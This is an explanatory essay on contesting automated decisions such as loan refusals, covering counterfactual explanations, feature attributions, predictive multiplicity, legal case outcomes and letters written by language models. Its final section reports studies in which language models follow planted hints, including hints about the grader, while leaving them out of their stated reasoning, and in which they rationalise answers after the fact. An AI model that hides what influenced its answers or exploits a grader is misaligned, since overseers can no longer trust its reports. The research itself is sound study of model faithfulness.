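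Test results can't replace a legally required explanation, and they can't settle whether someone is "suitable" when people disagree about what that means. They wouldn't reveal the mistake in Ruth's file either, so she needs evidence about her own case as well.

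## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge the decision

People who favor giving Ruth an explanation usually argue that it would let her contest the refusal. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, the EU's Court of Justice has called this the "main purpose" of the right to an explanation, and the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban consider it pointless to contest a decision without an explanation.

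How much an explanation helps Ruth depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is good enough to make the bank review her case from evidence that is good enough to make it reverse the refusal. An explanation can often get her a review, but it is much less likely to get her the loan.

### Mistakes somewhere near the case

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what an explanation can prove about a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose only 8% of people with Ruth's true income and debts actually default. The bank should have approved her, because its own limit is 10%. Its refusal is therefore wrong on the available data, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. The refusal is wrong in a stronger sense if Ruth would have repaid.

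An explanation describes what the model does, so to find a mistake Ruth has to compare it with what the model ought to do. People usually judge that by rules of thumb, such as that similar applicants should get similar answers. The paper proves that even when such a rule is correct, a conflict between it and a standard explanation shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near the person's case.

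Suppose the bank used an erratic model that refused Ruth but would have approved her with debts of £11,900. She could object that £100 makes no difference to whether she will repay. If she is right, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it might be the approval. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. It is absurd for a lender to prefer the larger request, but that doesn't show that the applicant should have had the smaller loan. They chose an overgrown decision tree for this example, and it was right 68% of the time, compared with 70% for approving everyone. The example therefore doesn't show how often such reversals happen, only that they can.

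LIME's scores for each input can show even less. Suppose they imply that a higher income would raise Ruth's estimated risk. If a higher income lowers the risk for people like her, and LIME has imitated the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates must be wrong. The decisions could still be right. If Ruth's true risk were 14% and the model estimated 16%, the bank would refuse her at either figure.

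The paper also considers anchors, which are sets of conditions that almost always lead the model to the same decision for similar people, whatever their other details. Suppose the model refuses nearly everyone like Ruth who owes more than £10,000, while an experienced loan officer is sure that ten years in the same job is enough for approval. If the officer is right, the model wrongly refuses people who owe that much but have been in their job for ten years. Ruth may not be one of them, and if she is, she can appeal to the officer's rule without the anchor.

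The paper ranks what a person might establish, from the weakest ground for reversal to the strongest:

| What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for someone similar | LIME, with a correct rule of thumb |
| The model's decision about someone similar | A counterfactual explanation or an anchor, with a correct rule of thumb |
| The decision about Ruth, given the kinds of data the bank uses | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
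| The decision about Ruth, given whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model left out |

Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so the first two rows give the bank little reason to change its decision about Ruth. The rules of thumb can also be wrong. For example, an 18-year-old can sign a loan contract and a 17-year-old can't, even if they are otherwise almost identical.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

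Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision, and the simplest is evidence that the data was wrong. If Ruth proves that she owes £2,000, and the model gives someone with her income and that debt a 9% risk, the bank can defend its refusal only by rejecting its own model's prediction. Other errors include duplicate entries and court records that belong to someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend showing people their data and letting them rerun the model with other values.

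A decision can also be wrong because the model lacked an important fact. If a professor suspects that a student used AI to write an essay, the student can produce dated drafts, but a detection program that examines only the finished essay can't take them into account. The paper proves that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the decision-maker uses it perfectly. In practice, the bank has no model that includes Ruth's new job, so she has to persuade someone there that it lowers her risk enough to change the decision. No evidence could have prevented some mistakes, such as rejecting an applicant who seemed hopeless but would have won the lottery and repaid.

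Predictive multiplicity is the least familiar kind of evidence. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that are equally good by every test it has, and 35 would approve Ruth while 65 would refuse her. Nobody knows which answer is correct on the available data, but one of them must be. If the bank should approve her, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if it should refuse her, 35 are. A bank that picks one of these models at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of deciding her case wrongly. In general,

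chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

For this result to hold, the data about Ruth must be correct. The bank's model must be a random draw from the same selection process as the other models, and the bank must have no good reason to think it better than the others. The true shares must also be 35% and 65%, but a bank can only estimate them from the models it trains, and on average such estimates make the minimum slightly too low.

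The 35% is the chance, before the bank picks a model, that it will pick one that misclassifies Ruth. A refusal, once made, doesn't necessarily have a 35% chance of being wrong, because all 65 of the models that refuse her may be right. Agreement among all 100 models wouldn't prove a decision right either, since models trained on the same flawed records could all make the same mistake. But Ruth can say that the bank might easily have approved her if it had made some arbitrary choice differently, such as the random number used to start the training. That is a strong argument for a careful review. It seems a weaker one for automatic reversal, which would require the bank to lend to people whom most of its models classify as too risky.

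Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders tell each person how much the models disagreed about her. The lender would have to choose the comparison models without looking at her details, since otherwise it could pick ones that agreed. The researchers acknowledge that training many models that all meet the same fairness standards would be expensive. They also assume that both sides want the right answer, and they leave open who should supply the evidence when the lender would rather not know it.

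### Which mistakes a counterfactual explanation reveals

That analysis sets aside discriminatory decisions, where counterfactual explanations can be most useful. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant called Kenji who would have been hired if he had been white, with everything else the same. He has good grounds to demand that the employer revoke the rejection, even if the model predicts job performance accurately.

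But Kenji may never receive that explanation. He would also have been hired with one more year of experience, and an employer that has to give the smallest sufficient change could tell him only that. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing whichever true explanation suits the decision-maker. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on any counterfactual involving a forbidden characteristic, even if it isn't the smallest change or the main reason for the decision.

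Checking for all of these takes more work than it seems. A model might still reject a black woman if the employer changed only her race or only her sex in her application, but accept her if it changed both. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. Some cases also need evidence from outside the model. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after personality tests, would have had to show that his bipolar disorder caused his low score and that it didn't affect his work. He had job reports that supported the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

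A counterfactual can also show that a generally sound pattern doesn't apply to someone. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the model is wrong about him. He can make that argument only if he knows about diet, anaemia and his own condition, and if the hospital gave him the counterfactual about veganism rather than one about sleep.

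Counterfactuals are least reliable at revealing wrong data, which is Ruth's problem. If the bank told her she would have passed with debts of £2,000, she would notice the error at once, because that is what she owes. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her she would have passed with an income of £45,000. She would then learn nothing about the card balance and might start looking for a better-paid job.

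### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart studied the outcomes of 168 cases from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries, in which people had contested decisions that involved algorithms. The decisions concerned jobs, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or court order for the claimants, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

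Among the cases that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had obtained some evidence about how the system behaved, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. That one success without evidence was in California, where officials restored access to unemployment benefits in response to a public outcry rather than proof of a mistake.

One successful case concerned iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare results across applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. By contrast, a Wisconsin court used a COMPAS risk score when it sentenced Eric Loomis, who couldn't find out how the program had weighed his details or compare himself with similar defendants. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score in 2016.

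The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Claimants with access to evidence won 34 of 36 cases in which the organisation had given a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 in which it had given none. All four who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. (The totals in this comparison differ slightly from the main ones.)

These figures don't show that access to evidence causes claimants to win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may give up, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart accepts that such selection almost certainly explains part of the pattern. The group without access is also very small, and 17 more of its cases were still unresolved. Stewart coded every case himself, and nobody else checked his judgement. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks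 later, he reached the same view on access in 47.

His rule for borderline cases may also have produced some of the difference. It counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific claim about the system, such as that it penalised people over 50, and as having none if their claims were general. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway. The safest conclusion is that a good explanation did not visibly make up for a lack of evidence, although four cases are too few to be sure.

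Stewart also identifies five points at which a challenge can fail:

1. The person doesn't know why the decision went against her.
2. She has an explanation but can't check it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. She can appeal, but there are no standards for deciding who should win.
5. She wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

An explanation helps only with the first point. His cases include six against online platforms in which the claimants had examined the algorithms in detail and still lost, because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If a credit agency admits a mistake but never updates the borrower's file, her challenge has failed at the last point.

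### Letting people test the model

Huang would let people choose some of the counterfactuals themselves, and so would Grote and Stewart. A person would submit altered versions of her application and see the model's output for each, without seeing how the model works. This would make explanation hacking harder. It would also let people use what they know about themselves, so Behm could ask about the personality test and Yaojun about his diet.

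Stewart describes a right to request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and run up to 50 tests on the version of the model that made it. In his example, an employer's software rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a test, the score rises to 0.71. That would entitle her to an appeal, at which the employer would have to justify the difference. A change that didn't reverse the result could also entitle her to an appeal, for example if it moved her by more than 15 percentile points. He presents these thresholds as starting points that regulators could adjust.

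Queries are limited because unlimited access might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. The limit also restricts what a person can discover, since fifty queries would cover every combination of five forbidden characteristics but not of six. Companies could also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them more fairly than real applications, as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties.

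A more basic problem is that people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her daily life well but not which part of it matters. A doctor knows what to ask her, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could do the same for people contesting decisions. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* describes an attempt at this, in which the researchers worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. However, case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works can use that knowledge to game it. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and gaming is acceptable.

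### What people think of explanations and appeals

Whether a process seems fair to people is separate from whether it helps them correct mistakes. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested perceived fairness in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw an explanation that combined a weight for each factor with counterfactuals (changes that would have led to a different decision), and others saw only which information Kim had supplied. The researchers also varied whether a bank employee checked cases in which the software was unsure, and whether Kim could appeal.

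Explanations improved people's opinion of the information Kim received, and appeals improved their opinion of the procedure. There was no evidence that the employee's involvement improved either opinion. Some participants still thought that Kim had little voice or influence even with an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal processes tested made a decision seem fairer. The experiment can't show whether explanations help people win appeals, because Kim was fictional and nobody actually appealed.

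In a preliminary study, researchers asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors the bank had used or how much each counted, and ten objected to the use of AI at all. A counterfactual about Kim's income would do little to help someone who thinks a person should have made the decision.

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and showed them a fictional letter accusing them of doing so illegally. The letter was based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not used. The participants wanted help understanding the decision, support in contesting it from officials and from others in the same position, and a clear account of who was responsible. The group was small and the situation hypothetical,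 but their answers fit the argument for case workers better than the idea that a clearer letter would be enough.

### What to give someone who suspects a mistake

Ruth's bank should start by sending her the data it used, because the other remedies depend on that data being correct. If the bank gave all 100 models data that included a debt she had already paid off, their agreement about her would mean very little.

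A person needs an explanation when the reason for a decision, rather than the data behind it, may be wrong. An applicant who confirms that her data is accurate still won't know whether the employer rejected her because of her age, and a claimant still won't know which rule the agency thinks she broke. The explanation should show the person what to dispute and give the organisation a reason to look again, but it doesn't have to prove her case.

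A test query is more useful than an explanation when a person has a specific suspicion that the explanation doesn't address. Maria's employer might truthfully have told her that she lacked a certificate, and she would never have learned that her graduation year affected the decision. If a person suspects that a close decision was arbitrary, the organisation should report how often equally good models disagree.

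When the problem is something the model leaves out, Ruth needs a human reviewer. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics and found that most respondents wanted the same ways to contest AI decisions as people already have for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review. The reviewer has to be willing to consider new facts and able to act on them. If the bank's reviewer ignores Ruth's new job and runs the same figures through the same model, the result will still be 16%.

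## Choosing how to produce the explanation

How Ruth's bank should produce an explanation depends largely on how it made the decision. If it applied written rules, a program can list the ones that led to her refusal. If it used a large learned model, the bank has to find the reason by experiment, and different methods may give different answers. The table starts with the methods that follow the decision most closely.

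| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How closely it follows the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off the rules | The rules and the person's details | The rules that refused her | Exactly |
| Inspecting a simple model | The model's weights or branches, and her details | The points each fact added, or her path through a tree | Exactly |
| Searching for counterfactuals | Her details and many runs of the model | Changes that would have reversed the decision | Each change is true of the model, but there may be many others |
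| Fitting feature attributions | Her details, other applicants' details and the model's outputs | A score for each input | Approximately |
| Having a language model narrate another system's decision | One of the results above, and her details | A paragraph | No better than the result it describes |
| Having a language model explain its own decision | A request for reasons | A paragraph | Unknown without separate tests |

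### Rules and simple models

A program that applies eligibility rules can record every rule an applicant failed to meet. The record is exact, but it will be incomplete if the program stops checking after the first failure. It also can't show that the applicant's details were correct.

A bank that has no written rules for predicting default can train a model small enough to read, such as a scorecard or a small decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model's explanation describes its logic exactly, whereas methods applied to a complex model afterwards only approximate its logic. The bank still has to show people the model it really uses. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes an earlier method that showed readers a shortened equation while the reported model was the full one.

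Simple models may be less accurate, but the evidence is mixed. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that a readable model using a few facts about LendingClub borrowers predicted about as well as an opaque model using all of them. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found a large difference when they tested several models on 6,517 applications from another set of loans, including 5,095 from people who repaid. Logistic regression would have refused 570 of the people who repaid, while a combination of five complex models would have refused only 40. Logistic regression also missed more of the defaults, 473 against 364. A bank that chose logistic regression for its clarity could have explained its refusals exactly, but it would have wrongly refused hundreds more borrowers.

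Logistic regression is only one of the simple methods. Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, so a bank has to try several on its own data. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train. Extra complexity doesn't always improve accuracy much. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models made only ten fewer mistakes than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

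### Choosing among counterfactuals

If the bank keeps a complex model, it can search for counterfactuals by changing Ruth's details and running the model again. Each one it finds is certain to be true of the model, but there may be hundreds. Many search programs try random changes and stop at the first that alters the decision, so running the search again can give a different answer.

This freedom allows the explanation hacking that Huang and Grote discuss. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a lender could do it. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have approved an otherwise identical man earning €28,000, or a woman of 31 earning €26,000 in a permanent job. The first counterfactual changes two facts and the second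 changes three, so a lender that promised to give the one with the fewest changes would have to reveal that her sex mattered.

The lender can avoid this by measuring the size of the changes instead. It puts each change on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. The first counterfactual scores √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.04 and the second √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.02, so the second is now closer. Both measures are defensible, and the lender can pick one after seeing the results.

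Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the standard the provider was supposed to follow. They tested whether an auditor could detect this. In one test, the provider claimed to be only minimising the number of changes in each counterfactual, but it also avoided any counterfactual that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the model and all the code found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. Of the first 100, 8 had a better explanation that the provider had withheld.

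An auditor who sees only the explanations has almost no chance of detecting that sensitive facts were hidden. Hiding them doesn't always make the explanations look worse. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted searches needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that providers fix the search method, the random starting values and the ranking rule in advance, and that regulators agree on standards for each industry. An auditor could then check that a provider had followed its stated procedure, but couldn't rule out that it had tried and discarded others first.

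### When attributions disagree

A ranked list of factors suits American credit law, which requires the principal reasons for a decision. But *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) notes that neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees a correct account of the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME and a common version of SHAP rely on random samples, so running them again on the same person changes their scores.

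The methods also disagree with each other. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had met this problem in their daily work. That study also compared six methods, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but only one of their top three, and that LIME's first factor came eleventh under SHAP. They had planned to average the two, but concluded that the result wouldn't represent a consensus.

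Methods sometimes disagree because they compare the applicant with different groups. Ruth's income, for example, counted heavily or not at all depending on whom the bank compared her with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a similar case. When the researchers compared a refused applicant with successful applicants whose payment histories were more like the applicant's own, heavy use of credit became the leading factor, although neither the applicant's record nor the model had changed. A bank should therefore check that two methods use the same comparison group before it treats their disagreement as a fault. If the methods use the same group and still disagree, Fresz and colleagues know of no established way to decide between them.

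Even an accurate attribution can leave out something the applicant needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 factors, while the lender's own loan grade, which already took previous defaults into account, ranked second. A letter based on the attributions would cite the grade and omit the default. Attributions can also differ between models of different types that make the same predictions, as *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports.

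*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that so much ambiguity lets a company with something to hide choose explanations that nobody can contest. A dishonest company could also rig the model itself. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered applications, many of which describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Hinns and colleagues cite research in which a model discriminated against real people but gave innocuous answers about unrealistic ones, so both methods made it look fair. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports a proof that such deception remains possible as long as auditors rely on explanations without inspecting the model. A regulator who suspects discrimination should therefore ask to inspect the model.

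### Having a language model write the letter

Few applicants could use a table of SHAP values, so researchers have begun giving such tables to language models and asking for a readable letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 400 adverse decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each model received the person's details and the three most important factors, with their SHAP values.

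The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly described whether a factor had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini did so 71.2% of the time. Neither model is recent, and newer ones may do better. Most of the mistakes were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, in which the letter presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For example, having one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently on the assumption that employers want more. More women than men had that much experience, so the letters were right about the most important factor for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

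Some letters contained invented reasons. For a third of the students assigned to remedial classes, the top three factors in the SHAP table all pointed towards passing. Two of the models presented such factors as risks, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". The table contributed to this mistake because its top three factors didn't explain the decision.

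The better models had a different fault. When given applicants' race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that race or gender had played no role. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with this assurance covered fewer of the other facts. Leaving out race solved this problem but did not correct the reversed facts.

Pratama and Tseng found that one letter reversed the effects of three factors. Someone who earned $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring system put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The letter, written by a small language model called Phi-2, attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate. It didn't mention the size of the loan. The prompt had told the model to use the factors supplied, but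 that instruction alone didn't prevent the errors. One letter from a small model can't show how often such errors happen.

Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that the letter cites only factors from the list, states each one's direction correctly, and includes the most important. If a letter fails, the bank sends a standard form instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that makes similar comparisons and returns the letter for correction. Both systems check the letter against the attributions, so they can't detect attributions that don't match the model.

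If the language model made the decision itself, there is no table to compare its explanation with. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations can still help people predict what a model will do, but nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it gives the real reason. A bank could avoid this problem by using the language model only to extract figures from Ruth's documents and having a scorecard make the decision.

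### A true reason followed by another refusal

An explanation produced by any method can be true and still lead someone to the wrong remedy. In the public housing example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, the letter truthfully cited the family's assets but did not mention that their home would lead to another refusal.

That letter lacked what Arunkumar V calls recourse validity. An explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could get the same request approved. A student who wants a particular grant gains nothing from learning that a different one would have been approved.

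One true reason for a refusal gives the person recourse only if it shares a fact with every other reason, where a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal by itself. If an explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons, the person can change everything it cites and that reason will still lead to a refusal. Some change to the cited facts will work if they include at least one changeable fact from every reason.

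The housing family had two reasons with nothing in common, {assets} and {home}, so citing only one was not enough. Suppose instead that a bank refuses anyone with high debts and a low income, and also anyone with high debts and less than a year in their job. An applicant with all three problems has the reasons {debts, income} and {debts, job}. A letter that cites only debts and income is recourse-valid, because paying off the debts would remove both reasons. But the applicant might find extra income instead and be refused for the second reason. Recourse validity means only that changing some of the cited facts would reverse the refusal, so the letter may not tell the applicant which ones to change.

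Arunkumar V wrote seven sets of real rules as programs. Four control access to software systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In six of the seven, when several reasons for a refusal applied, a single correct reason failed to give recourse in 95% to 100% of cases. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so any one of them gave recourse. These results come from the rules alone, not from explanations written by a language model. They count every combination of facts equally, so they don't show how often real applicants are refused for several reasons at once.

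The experiment then used 420 refusals, half with several reasons and half with one. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations, usually after reading the rules, the application and the decision. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could lead to approval. The author checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict for 95% of them.

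On refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse varied widely:

| Language models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |

Letting four of the open models reason before answering raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. But even the commercial models averaged only 84% when there were four or more separate reasons.

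Asking whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts cited revealed the failures, but checking whether the explanations were correct didn't. Given one explanation that offers recourse and one that doesn't, random guessing would pick the one with recourse half the time. Checking for a true reason picked it 49% of the time, and asking another language model whether the reasons were correct picked it 56% to 62% of the time. When asked whether changing the cited facts would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna picked it 97% of the time, although a weaker model managed only 67%.

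Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%. The explanations also became longer, and those from most of the small models included more irrelevant facts. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three small models tested. When Arunkumar V followed the models' advice exactly, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval. A complete list of reasons worked out by the program helped these three models most. With it, 95% of their explanations gave recourse on average.

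An agency that has that list needs a language model mainly to put the reasons into plain words, not to find them. It can also use the program to identify refusals the person can do nothing about. In the three benefit systems, these made up between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons, because at least one reason rested on something the person can't change, such as citizenship or a lifetime ban. The study didn't measure whether the language models tell people when they can do nothing, but an honest letter should say so.

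### An order of preference

An organisation that decides by written rules should have a program list every rule that led to the refusal and test which changes would reverse it. This takes programming time and makes letters longer. American lenders may hesitate, since the official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But if five rules each bar an applicant separately and her letter gives only four reasons, she could fix those four problems and still be refused for the fifth. The main exception is computer security, where a full list of reasons could help an attacker.

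For predictions such as credit risk, the organisation should first try several simple models on its own data and count the additional people each would wrongly refuse. If there are few, the exact explanation a simple model provides is probably worth it. If there are as many as in Pratama and Tseng's test of logistic regression, it isn't, because a wrongly refused borrower would rather have the loan than an exact explanation.

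If a complex model is clearly better, the organisation should send people the figures it used and several counterfactuals, found by a procedure fixed in advance. For Ruth, these would include one about her income and one about her debts. Where the law requires principal reasons, the organisation can take them from attributions, provided that it always uses the same method and comparison group. It also has to keep each version of the model and pay someone independent to inspect it.

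A language model can make any of these results easier to read, with automatic checks on the letters it writes and a standard letter to replace any that fail. If the model made the decision itself, the organisation should use the model's own account of it only as a last resort, and should test that account before sending it to anyone.

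## Why a language model's stated reasons may not be its reasons

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model rejects Ruth's application, and when a loan officer asks why, it replies that her debts are too high for her income. That may be the reason, but the way the model generates text means it could have given the same reply if it had rejected her for her postcode.

### What happens when someone asks why

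A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in all the text so far, calculates how probable each possible next token is, and picks one, usually one of the most probable. The software adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. Given the bank's instructions and Ruth's application, the model produces the word "Refuse".

When the loan officer types "Why did you refuse her?", the software adds the question after the application and the word "Refuse", and the model continues the text as before. In the human writing the model learned from, a question like this usually comes before the kind of sensible reason a banker would give. Ruth's debts are large for her income, so the model is likely to mention them whatever led to the refusal. Another model that had no part in the decision could give the same answer after reading the same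 text.

The model still has some access to its earlier work, however. Each calculation produces a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, and later calculations can use the activations from earlier text as well as the words themselves. These activations may therefore preserve some trace of what led to the refusal. An experiment with the word "bread", described below, suggests that Herrewijnen and colleagues go too far in saying that models have no access to it. But the model doesn't have to use this trace. If the bank copies the application and the refusal into a newer model and asks that model for reasons, the newer model won't have the activations from the original decision.

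### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can occasionally compare a model's self-explanation with what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the activations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. One calculation estimated the size of the answer while another, running in parallel, worked out its last digit exactly. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95.

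When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to calculate internally without such guidance. If so, the explanation and the answer came from separate skills, and improving one needn't improve the other.

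The example concerns one kind of problem in an old model, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what a model computes. The mismatch is probably not unique to Claude, though. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, which also differs from the method taught in school. The Claude example also shows that a correct answer is no evidence for the accompanying explanation, because carrying the 1 would also have given 95.

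### Reasoning written before the answer

The bank could tell the model to write out its reasoning before deciding. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it at length. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can influence the decision, because each sentence becomes part of the input for what follows. If the model writes that Ruth's debts are 40% of her income, its decision can depend on that sentence.

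But the application is still part of the input, so Ruth's postcode can affect the decision directly without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning can also start from its conclusion. Anthropic gave Claude a calculation it couldn't easily do, the cosine of a large number, along with a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it. It wrote those steps before the answer, but they were a post hoc rationalisation.

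### Planted hints

Looking inside a model is slow, so most researchers add something to the prompt that might change the model's answer and check whether it appears in the stated reasoning. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch and should appear in a faithful chain of thought.

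Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, with hints that lowered models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes some of these hints, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a claim that an authority favoured one option. The models followed the hints but gave other reasons for their answers.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

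Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count as describing its influence.

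Young ran a larger test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of those cases. The figure ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Cases in which the models acknowledged it |
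|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 70% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

All three studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39%, 59% and 75%. Young attributes the gap between the lowest and highest scores partly to his more explicit hints, and partly to a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Classifying the responses is also difficult, and a second method raised Young's overall figure from 70% to 83%. In some apparent omissions, the hint may not have influenced the answer, because Chua and Evans found that models change 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason. These experiments show that models often leave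 out something that influenced them, but a bank can't use them to work out how often its own model will do so.

The bank would also have to decide which text to keep. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 88% of the chains of thought in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may only reflect brevity, since a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a bank that saved only the final answer would usually lose the mention of the hint.

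### What loan decisions leave out

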